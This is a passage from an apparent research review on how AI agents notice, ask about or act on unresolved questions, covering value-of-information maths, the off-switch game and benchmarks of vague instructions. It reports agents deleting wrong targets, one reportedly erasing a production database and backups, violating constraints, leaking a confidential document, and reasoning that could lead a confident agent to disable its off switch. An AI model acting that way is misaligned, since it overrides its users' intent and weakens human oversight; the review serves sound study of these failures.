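As printed, only the short template has a field for assumptions, yet failures from unsupported assumptions fell much more with the long one. People may find it harder to list what they are taking for granted than to answer a specific question, such as what the program must never do. An agent's designer could likewise have the model go through a list of likely gaps instead of asking it what it has assumed.

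Onagh and Nayebi also report that specifications with acceptance criteria did worse, and suggest that people added the criteria to harder specifications. A simpler explanation is that the long template, as printed, has no field for acceptance criteria either, so most people who wrote them would have been in the group with the short template.

The difference between the groups is large and statistically significant in a direct comparison. In a second analysis that adjusted for the task, the long template roughly halved the expected number of failures, but the result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only one of the 24 people with the long template passed every test. The hidden tests also covered plausible rules that the task description never mentioned, so a participant who chose a different reasonable rule and wrote it down clearly could still fail.

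The templates also changed how people judged their programs. Without a specification, they overestimated the share of tests they would pass by about 23 percentage points. With the long template, they underestimated it by about 22. The average error was almost the same size and only its direction changed, though Onagh and Nayebi call this better calibration. The group with the short template was the most accurate at first, overestimating by about 6 points. Underestimation is probably the safer error before running a program that deletes data, since it encourages further checks.

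This experiment shows the benefit of answering questions early. It doesn't show whether keeping them open helps, because the participants had nobody to ask about what the user wanted and filled each gap with their own decision. It's also unclear whether the benefit came from writing the specification or from the model's use of the text. Among people with a template, those who reused more of their specification in their prompts failed fewer tests (14.1 against 19.5), but this difference wasn't significant after adjustment.

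### Premises with a recorded status

A record can cover both open and settled decisions if each entry has a status. Jain, Khurana and colleagues (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, propose this for assistants that help experts make decisions. A premise is a statement that helps justify an action, and it has one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Example for the deletion tool |
|---|---|---|
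| Draft | Someone has proposed it | "Nobody needs a staging database after 90 days" |
| Contested | Someone or something has cast doubt on it | An engineer reports using a database that is 120 days old |
| Committed | The evidence meets the expert's standard | The logs show no other use after 90 days, and the engineer has moved to a new database |
| Rejected | The expert has ruled it out | The team finds several older databases in regular use |

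The system allows an important action only if every premise it depends on has the status "committed", or if the expert overrides the rule and the system logs the risk. A language model may propose changes, but a separate program checks them and enforces the rule. Jain and colleagues contrast this with IBIS, which in their view documents the reasons for a decision but doesn't control whether anyone acts on it.

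In one example, a physics teacher plans to move a student to harder material because he scored 85% on routine exercises. The plan depends on the premise that high scores show understanding. When the student can't explain the idea or use it in a new setting, the premise becomes contested. The assistant then suggests a short test in which the student explains the idea himself, rather than more exercises, since another high score wouldn't show whether he understands.

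Premises and questions need slightly different records. If a system stores "Which database does the user mean?" as premises, it needs two, "the user means A" and "the user means B", and a rule that it can't commit both. If it rejects both, the question is still open, but no premise records that. The system can avoid this by storing the question with its possible answers and giving each answer its own status.

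Like open-question records, the rule covers only what somebody has thought to record. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, a position paper with no experiment, predicts that such a system would help people reach decisions of the same quality sooner, judge better when to trust the assistant, and avoid reopening settled questions in later sessions.

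## Choosing whether to ask, look, assume or wait

An agent with an open question can ask someone, look for the answer itself, act on an assumption or wait. SQ-BCP tries its remedies in a fixed order, but the best choice depends on what is at stake. An agent can use decision theory to weigh the resources needed to get an answer against the difference the answer would make.

### What an answer is worth

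The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is how much better an agent would do, on average, if it learned the correct answer before choosing an action. The decision theorist Ronald Howard set out the idea in a 1966 paper. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites an earlier version from 1959, which measures the benefit in money. If u(d, x) is the payoff of choice d when the answer is x, then:

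EVPI = E[max_d u(d, x)] − max_d E[u(d, x)]

E is the average over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. In the first term, the agent learns the answer and then makes the best choice for it. In the second, it must make one choice without knowing the answer.

Suppose the user means database A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Deleting the right database is worth 10, deleting the wrong one costs 100, and asking the user costs 1:

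| Choice | Payoff if the user means A | Payoff if the user means B | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A | 10 | −100 | −23 |
| Delete B | −100 | 10 | −67 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then delete | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without an answer, the agent should do nothing, which gets it 0. With an answer, it would always get 10 before subtracting the penalty for asking. The answer is therefore worth 10 − 0 = 10, far more than that penalty.

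Now suppose a backup makes mistakes reversible, so that a wrong deletion loses only 2. Deleting A has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, and the answer is worth 3.6. The agent should still ask, because asking lowers the payoff by only 1. If the probability of A is 0.95, however, deleting A has an expected payoff of 9.4 and the answer is worth only 0.6. The agent should then delete A without asking and record "the user means A" as an assumption.

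How confident the agent should be before acting therefore depends on the penalty for a mistake. If p is the probability of A and c is the penalty for a wrong deletion, the answer is worth (1 − p) × (10 + c) when deleting A beats doing nothing. If asking carries a penalty of 1, the agent should ask when it is less than 99.1% sure of A if c is 100, but only when it is less than 91.7% sure if c is 2.

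The agent could also look for evidence. Suppose an old chat log points to the right database 80% of the time. If it points to A, the probability of A rises from 70% to 90%. With a penalty of 100 for a wrong deletion, 90% is still too low to justify deleting A, and a log that points to B leaves even more doubt. The agent would do nothing in either case, so reading the log has no value. With a penalty of 2, the agent would delete whichever database the log pointed to, and reading the log would have a value of 1.2.

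*The Value of Information and Control*, a section of an AI textbook, states that an imperfect source is never worth more than a perfect one. People are imperfect sources too. If the user names the wrong database 5% of the time and a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 100, the value of asking falls from 10 to about 5. The agent can delete A if the user replies "A", but the less expected reply, "B", is only 89% likely to be right, so the agent should ask the user to confirm it.

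Waiting makes sense if the answer will arrive anyway. If the user is going to name the database at tomorrow's meeting and the delay lowers the payoff by 0.5, waiting has an expected payoff of 9.5, compared with 9 for interrupting them now. Meanwhile, the agent can take any steps that don't depend on the answer.

All these payoffs are invented, and a real agent would need some way to estimate them. The estimates don't always have to be precise. In the first example, asking is the best choice whenever the penalty for asking is below 10.

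### Questions that change no decision

Resolving an unknown has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. Suppose company policy requires a fresh backup before every deletion. The agent may be completely unsure whether an older backup exists, but it has to make a new one either way. An agent that always asked about whatever it was most unsure of could therefore ask a question whose answer makes no difference.

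The textbook also shows that making a fact true can be worse than observing it. In its example, an agent decides whether to report a fire and can first check for smoke. If the agent controls the smoke without knowing whether there is a fire, its expected payoff falls from −22.6 to −23.2, because smoke no longer indicates a fire. Similarly, a database agent that shut down every job would no longer be able to see which ones use A.

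Two questions can also be worthless separately but valuable together. Suppose the user wants to delete the standby copy of a database, which is either A or B. A configuration file names the original standby, and a log shows whether the two databases have since swapped roles. Both facts are 50–50 and independent:

| What the agent reads | Probability that A is the standby | Best choice | Expected payoff |
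|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | Do nothing | 0 |
| Only the file | 50% | Do nothing | 0 |
| Only the log | 50% | Do nothing | 0 |
| Both | 0% or 100% | Delete the standby | 10 |

Knowing the original standby doesn't help if the agent doesn't know whether the roles have changed. An agent that estimated the value of each source separately would read neither. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) uses the same structure with two random bits, where the quantity to predict is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The best prediction stays at ½ until both bits are known.

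In *Informational Substitutes* (2017), Chen and Waggoner call two pieces of information complements if each is worth more once the agent has the other, and substitutes if each is worth less. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes. Temperature and dew point are complements, because rain is most likely when the two are close.

Whether questions are substitutes or complements affects how an agent can choose among them on a limited budget. Chen and Waggoner show that if the questions are substitutes, efficient algorithms can find a selection worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible one. If they are complements, no algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value without checking exponentially many combinations. The field for dependent steps in an open-question record can help because it shows which questions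 bear on the same decision, so the agent can estimate their value together.

### When the unknown is what a person wants

The same calculation can give an agent a reason to let a person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that is considering an action of unknown value U to a human. The robot wants to maximise value for the human and has three options:

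- **Act without permission.** The expected payoff is E[U].
- **Switch itself off.** The payoff is 0.
- **Propose the action and wait.** A rational human allows it if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative, so the expected payoff is E[max(U, 0)].

The gain from waiting over the better of the other two options is:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is the value of information again, where the information comes from the human's decision. The value can't be negative if the human is rational, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

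If the database agent proposes to delete A, U is 10 with probability 0.7 and −100 with probability 0.3. Asking for permission first has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Without asking, the agent's best option is to do nothing, which has a payoff of 0, so asking for permission is worth 7. Asking "Which database do you mean?" was worth 10, because the user could also direct the agent to B. If a mistake has a payoff of only −2, asking for permission is worth just 0.6, which is less than the penalty for asking, but asking which database the user means is still worth 3.6. A designer who only lets the agent ask for approval can therefore underestimate the value of interrupting the user.

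The human's decision also has to depend on the value of the action. If the user approves requests at random, waiting is never better than the best of the other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain is:

σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

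Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. The first term is larger when the robot is less certain and the human responds more strongly to the action's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

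### If the agent becomes confident

The incentive to wait shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain of U, and can become negative if the human also makes mistakes. Suppose the database agent is 99.9% sure that the user means A, a wrong deletion does 100 units of harm, and the user makes the wrong approval decision 2% of the time. Asking for permission prevents about 0.1 units of expected harm but loses about 0.2 by blocking correct deletions. An agent that maximises expected payoff would delete A without asking.

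*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's objection to the approach of Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, which is that an agent has no further reason to defer once it has learned all it can about human preferences. This is most dangerous if the agent's picture of those preferences is wrong. The post's example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, but not about whether people want the paperclips.

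Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a related gap in their own model, in which the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

One response is that a well-informed agent sometimes shouldn't defer. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a later result that an agent can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their literal instructions. But this response works only if the agent's confidence is justified, and the objection is about cases where it isn't.

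Designers could instead try to match the agent's uncertainty to the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot creates the most value this way, since an overconfident robot is difficult to correct and an underconfident one is less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. Matching uncertainty to the evidence doesn't fully answer the objection either, because the agent can still become very confident as the evidence grows.

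Other researchers want deference that doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes it a separate objective that takes priority over the task. *The Veto Variable* describes Elliott Thornley's proposal for an agent that has no preference about how long it runs, and so has no reason to resist shutdown. A database agent can use a simpler version, a fixed rule that only a reply from the user can settle which database they mean. The agent will occasionally ask an unnecessary question, but it can't override the rule with a confident guess.

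Whether to ask also depends on who has better information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to cases where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI always defers if the human is better informed, but has no incentive to defer, even to a perfectly rational human, if it sees everything the human sees. The database agent can't observe what the user has in mind, so it has good reason to ask. It has little reason to ask the user whether a backup exists if it has just checked the backup system and the user hasn't. However, in the paper's model, giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI less willing to defer.

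### Asking when several options remain

Most LLM agents don't calculate the value of an answer. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, an early and simpler approach in which a robot asks for help when more than one action remains plausible. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal. The robot proceeds as follows:

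1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The program keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. Suppose the robot should succeed 85% of the time and there are 400 examples. For each one, the program calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the 341st, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. If that value is 0.7, the program keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. With 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, both remain and the robot asks.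 (In practice, Ren and colleagues adjust the calculation slightly to account for chance in the choice of examples.)

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A weaker model gives the correct option a low probability more often, which lowers the threshold and leads to more questions. In the kitchen tests, the robot asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5. The guarantee depends on new situations resembling the examples, the text description of the scene being right, the robot's actions working, and people answering correctly.

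Ren and colleagues also tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted food according to a person's partly stated preferences. They compared it with a simpler method that adds options, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a set level. They adjusted that level so that both methods chose correct plans equally often:

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps at which the robot asked | Tasks with at least one question |
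|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler method | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never ask | 38% | 0% | 0% |

Without the adjustment, a robot using the simpler method asked for help at 87% of steps. KnowNo reduced the number of questions, but the robot still asked at more than half of its steps, so it was not very independent.

KnowNo also doesn't account for how harmful different mistakes would be. A robot using it can ask which of two equally suitable drinks to fetch, yet act without asking when its model is too confident that the metal bowl is safe. The guarantee covers only the overall success rate, so an 85% target allows a 15% failure rate even if the failures are the most dangerous cases. Under a value-of-information rule, the robot would ask about the bowls more often and the drinks less often.

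### Separating an unclear request from a difficult action

KnowNo needs the probabilities that a language model assigns to its options, and many commercial models don't reveal them. Later agents often ask the model to state its confidence in words or numbers. But a single score can be misleading because it doesn't show why confidence is low. A shopping agent may have low confidence because the website has hundreds of similar shirts, or because the user never said which colour they wanted, and only the second is a reason to ask the user.

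*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the model report two numbers at each step. Request uncertainty is 0 if the request has only one correct interpretation, 0.5 if the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence is how sure the model is that its next action will help. The model reports request uncertainty before choosing an action, and if it is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification.

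Matsnev tested five models on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version. The table averages the results over the five models. F1 measures how well the agent's decision to ask matched the incomplete requests:

| Method | F1, shopping | Tasks completed, shopping | F1, household | Tasks completed, household |
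|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 10.0% | 0.39 | 41.2% |
| One confidence score, kept in the log | 0.21 | 7.9% | 0.50 | 41.1% |
| Two separate scores | 0.46 | 10.3% | 0.68 | 37.3% |

Separating the scores improved F1 considerably, but the new method still scores well below an agent that asks about every request on shopping tasks, and barely above it on household tasks. Such an agent would find all the incomplete requests and be right half the time, for an F1 of about 0.67.

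Better decisions about when to ask also didn't lead to many more completed tasks. With DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, the share of household tasks completed fell from 54.0% with a single score to 22.9% with two. The agent asked about 93% of the incomplete requests, but its error rates imply that it also asked about roughly two-thirds of the complete ones. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.88 and task completion rose to 34.8%. GPT-5.1 asked too rarely on shopping tasks, where it questioned only one in ten incomplete requests. Like the unnecessary requests for information in ClosureBench, these results show that a threshold that works well for one model can work poorly for another.

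Across all five benchmarks in the study, including three without altered requests, average task completion was 28.6% with one score, 27.8% when the agent kept that score in its log, and 27.0% with two scores. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution" and argues that assessing uncertainty leaves the model less reasoning for the task. In some failed runs, the model discussed at length whether the request was clear and thought little about the action, which supports this explanation. But each average comes from at most 2,500 runs, so differences of 0.8 points could be due to chance. A language model may be distracted by unhelpful information that, in theory, an agent can always ignore.

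The stated confidence would also be a poor basis for calculating an answer's value. With GPT-5.1, confidence was higher than the success rate for every method and benchmark, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. If the database agent were 95% confident but right only 70% of the time, then in the reversible case it would value an answer at 0.6 instead of 3.6 and wouldn't ask.

Training may work better than prompting. Matsnev cites SAGE-Agent, in which reinforcement learning raised a small model's accuracy on clarification decisions from 36.5% to 65.2%.

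### Looking before planning the task

An agent can investigate unknowns about its environment without asking anyone. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (Fang and Ke, 2025) describes InfoSeeker, which has a language model plan these investigations separately from the task. In each round, the model plans actions to gather information, carries them out and summarises what it learned before planning actions for the task. If the task fails, the next round starts with another investigation.

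In one test, a miscalibrated controller shifted every position the agent sent to a robot arm. Other agents kept replanning but still assumed the arm would go where they sent it. InfoSeeker first moved the arm to several positions, measured the error and corrected for it.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed within 100 actions, including those used for gathering information. In each task, Fang and Ke hid something from the agent or made it behave unexpectedly. "Best other" is the highest score among four other methods:

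| Task | Best other, Gemini 2.0 Flash | InfoSeeker, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Best other, GPT-4o | InfoSeeker, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with shifted positions | 6 | 80 | 12 | 22 |
| Robot with reversed directions | 18 | 46 | 8 | 44 |
| Mixing paint in a dirty container | 60 | 80 | 76 | 78 |
| Mixing paint with wrong labels | 6 | 14 | 10 | 36 |
| Building one stack of blocks | 22 | 62 | 20 | 34 |
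| Building several stacks of blocks | 36 | 34 | 50 | 26 |

InfoSeeker's headline gain of 74 percentage points comes from the robot arm task with Gemini. With GPT-4o, the gain on the same task was 10 points. On the task with several stacks, InfoSeeker did worse than the best other method with both models.

Warning the other agents that something might be wrong helped much less than planning an investigation. On the task with one stack, where the agent didn't know whether it was already holding a block, the warning raised the best score among the other agents from 22% to 28%, while InfoSeeker scored 62%. Gathering information can also reduce the total number of actions. In a separate test on this task, a basic planner completed 42% of tasks after 310 actions, while InfoSeeker completed 72% after 135.

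On a travel-planning benchmark, InfoSeeker's success rate was 6.1%, compared with 5.6% for the best other methods. But it detected that "Washington" could mean the state or the capital, which the other methods missed. This ambiguity is closer to the database agent's problem, because more experiments wouldn't reveal which Washington the user meant.

InfoSeeker's prompt requires the agent to investigate before every plan, without estimating whether the answer could change that plan. Its summaries can also be wrong or irrelevant, and Fang and Ke say this sometimes misleads the planner. InfoSeeker's experiments, like the moves in Coin Collector, took place in simulations, where a mistake wastes only a step.

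## Whether language models notice what is missing

Before an agent can record an open question, it has to notice one. For "the old staging database", this involves three separate abilities:

- If someone asks whether the request is ambiguous, the model can answer that both A and B fit.
- While it works on the deletion, it notices the same problem without a prompt.
- Once it has noticed, it asks or stops instead of deleting A.

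Most studies measure whether a model flags a gap, asks about it or stops. These behaviors are only indirect evidence of whether an agent records open questions, since it could record a question and continue with other steps, or ask one without recording it.

### Recognising ambiguity on request

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has a different answer for each film version. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they had to answer it, and a separate model checked whether the response included a clarifying question. The table gives the results for six of the models in percent:

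| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ambiguous questions it asked about when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |

The gap between the first and last columns is the paper's main finding, but the judgments are weak evidence that the models know which questions are ambiguous. Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. If we average each model's accuracy on ambiguous and clear questions, the ten models score between 51% and 62%, and guessing would score 50%. An agent that asked one of these models to list the ambiguities in a request would probably record many unnecessary questions.

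The prompt in the second test told the models to answer, which discouraged them from asking for clarification. Their requests for clarification were also poorly targeted. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B, two of the three models that asked most, asked slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask for clarification even less often. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but no model asked about more than 2.4% of them. GPT-4o also labeled fewer ambiguous questions as ambiguous (62.4%, down from 80.3%). Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as a sign that a question is answerable. A database agent could make the same mistake after finding an old setup guide that mentions only database A, even though the guide doesn't show which database the user means.

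When identifying ambiguity, the models were also more likely than people to point out that several things share a name, and less likely to point out that a question's scope was unclear. A model with this tendency might ask which database to delete but not whether to delete its backups too.

All of these models are old by late 2026. (The main results name Claude 3.5 models, but an appendix table for a related test names 4.5 versions.)

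### Signals inside the model

A model's internal state can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studies questions that have no valid answer, such as the result of the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")`. This raises an error because numbers have no `startswith` function, but models sometimes answer "True".

Du and Hu looked for a single direction in each model's internal state that separates impossible questions from answerable ones before the model starts writing. Across 11 models, the average separation score was 0.939, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The direction was almost unrelated to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests. In several models, strengthening the internal state along this direction made them more likely to point out that a question was invalid, while comparable random changes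 did not. Du and Hu conclude that models often represent that a question is impossible but don't use that information when responding.

This supports treating detection and action as separate abilities, but the finding may not extend to vague requests. The Python expression breaks a rule the model learned in training, whereas "the old staging database" is ambiguous only because of what is on this particular server.

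### Agents that guess the target

In 2026, a coding agent at the company PocketOS was reportedly working on a staging task when it deleted the production database and its backups. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* as a reason for building UnderSpecBench, which tests how agents respond to vague instructions for maintaining software systems.

The benchmark has 69 families of tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. For each one, Ji and colleagues varied the instruction in three ways:

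- Intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one.
- Target also has four levels, from a unique name to a description such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Reach has two levels, a contained system and a shared or production system.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts. The environment and the correct action stay the same, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. After each run, a program compares the environment with its earlier state and checks the log of actions. It records whether the agent did what the user intended, changed the wrong object or went beyond the permitted scope.

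The table shows how often each agent acted, crossed a boundary or asked a question:

| Agent program and model | Acted, % of all runs | Crossed a boundary, % of all runs | Crossed a boundary, % of runs with an action | Asked, % of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 27.9 | 58 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 32.2 | 56 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 83.0 | 46.3 | 56 | 1.7 |
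| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 27.0 | 56 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 32.6 | 68 | 31.8 |

In the paper, 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs crossed a boundary. The abstract reports 55.8% to 67.8%, but the introduction and detailed results show that this range counts only the runs in which the agent acted.

Unclear targets caused the most damage. When the instruction named the target uniquely, 67.9% of actions were correct and stayed within scope. At the vaguest level, only 8.6% were, and 75.1% affected the wrong object. Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less clear, but not often enough to prevent these errors.

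The possible harm hardly affected whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones, though asking is more valuable when a mistake would do more harm. Ji and colleagues suggest that the model has an obvious question to ask when the target is unclear, while a more dangerous setting doesn't point to any particular missing fact.

The program around the model also affects how often it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex program but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a plan. Ji and colleagues think Codex may make asking easier by offering it as an explicit tool, but they didn't test this.

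The agents ran with confirmation prompts disabled, so nobody could stop a mistaken command. Prompts might have prevented some of the damage, though Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that Claude Code users approve 93% of the prompts they see. The results also depend on the benchmark's mix of clear and vague instructions, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. The tests didn't include the strongest models of the time.

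### Unclear goals and unstated limits

UnderSpecBench varies how clearly an instruction states the task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also varies what the agent knows about the limits on its actions. The researchers adapted 48 tasks and removed one part of each or made it ambiguous: the goal, the context needed to do the work, or the constraints on what the agent may do. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four agent programs.

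The table gives average results in percent. Nobody replied when an agent asked a question, so the last column is an estimate. For each run with a question, it substitutes the same agent's average result on the complete instructions:

| Instructions | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both | Both, if questions had received full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
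| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents usually failed to finish when the goal was missing, partly because some stopped to ask. When constraints were missing, agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but they almost always violated the constraints they hadn't been given. They rarely asked about constraints, so answers would have helped little.

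The result for missing constraints needs careful interpretation because agents were judged by rules they hadn't seen. A model can't recognise a specific prohibition that nobody has mentioned, though it could ask whether any data is off limits. The result for ambiguous constraints is better evidence of a failure to notice, since those agents had some information about the rule and still broke it in more than half of the runs.

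As in UnderSpecBench, the agent program made a large difference. In NullClaw, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three programs.

### Answers that hide the gap

A wrong guess is harder to detect when the result is a well-sourced report. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that search for documents and write long answers. To learn what people leave out, they compared researchers' initial queries with their later, clearer ones. The most common omissions were scope (45% of 176 pairs), precise terms (37%) and preferences about the answer (33%). They then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions.

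The answers met the users' original needs less well, especially when the scope or the precise terms were missing. But for the two agents that cited sources, the citations supported the answers' claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked only the sources would miss the problem.

Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' responses into "Ask", "Assume" and "Unaware". "Unaware" was the most common label for every agent. It means neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned a gap, so it doesn't rule out an internal signal like the one Du and Hu found. When agents did mention a gap, they usually stated an assumption and continued.

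Stating an assumption didn't improve the answers. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers that mentioned no gap. This may be because agents mainly notice the most serious gaps, which are also the hardest to guess correctly. A stated assumption still gives the user something to correct, much as AssumptionMiner's records do for code.

### When repeated answers agree

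If models don't report gaps themselves, a program could look for signs of uncertainty by giving the same model the same request several times. When the request is for code, the program can run each answer on the same inputs and group the answers that behave alike. More than one group suggests that the request can be read in several ways, and some tools use the differences to write a clarifying question.

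*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) shows that comparing a model's programs for the same request can fail to reveal that the request is ambiguous. One task asks for the largest value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests expected the largest whole number. Because the programs all agreed, they gave no sign that the request could be read another way. Richter and Papadakis call agreement on a single behaviour "semantic collapse", and call it detrimental when that behaviour is wrong.

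One study tested three models on short programming tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Vague wording increased disagreement among the sampled programs by a factor of 2.79 on average. But all ten programs sampled for a task still behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks. On 23% to 55% of the tasks, all ten behaved in the same wrong way.

"Wrong" here means different from the original task, and a wrong reading may still have fitted the altered description. The problem is that the samples don't show that there was a choice. Results also varied between benchmarks. Vague wording didn't increase detrimental collapse on a set of competition problems that kept their example inputs and outputs.

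More samples help only to a point. Suppose k samples all agree. With confidence 1 − δ, the chance that the next one would differ is at most ε, where:

k = log δ ÷ log(1 − ε)

At 95% confidence, ten matching samples rule out only a chance above about 26% that the model would choose a different reading. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 samples per task, which would cost over $391 for the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The samples measure only how consistently the model chooses a reading. If it always picks database A because A is listed first, 300 matching answers are no evidence of which database the user means.

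Collapse also limits tools that ask questions only when samples disagree. In a simulation with GPT-4.1-mini and ambiguous tasks, one such tool raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, well below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. On 23.0% of the tasks, it returned a wrong program without asking a question. Its questions could also miss the main problem. For example, if two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the tool asks about empty lists.

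### Knowing when not to act

In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues published AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets for testing whether models decline questions they can't properly answer, including questions that are vague, have false premises or have unknown answers. According to *EARS* (2026), the main finding is that strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain. The prompt reproduced in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) shows that the benchmark's judge model is told whether a response should have been an abstention before deciding whether it was one, which could influence its verdict.

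*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test to agents that use tools. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is safe to carry out. The other has a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that means the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

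Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini carried out more of the safe tasks (90.5%, compared with 76.5% for Opus), while Opus held back on more of the others (79.0%, compared with 65.4% for Gemini). On pairs with an ambiguous action, the kind most like the staging database request, the best score was only 53.3%, from GLM-5.

The older models Su and Cardie tested almost never asked, but the newer agents in these results correctly held back on an average of 59.1% of the tasks where they should have. Newer Claude and Gemini models also improved at holding back, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back. Models can therefore improve at holding back, but they don't automatically do so as their general ability increases. These models date from mid-2026,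 and their successors may do better.

Noticing a problem didn't always stop an agent. GPT-5.4 quoted a label marking a document as confidential, then produced the document's contents. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. As in UnderSpecBench, the stakes had little effect. Responses counted as refusals on 63.0% of tasks that would change something and 62.0% of tasks that only required information.

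### Training models to stop or ask

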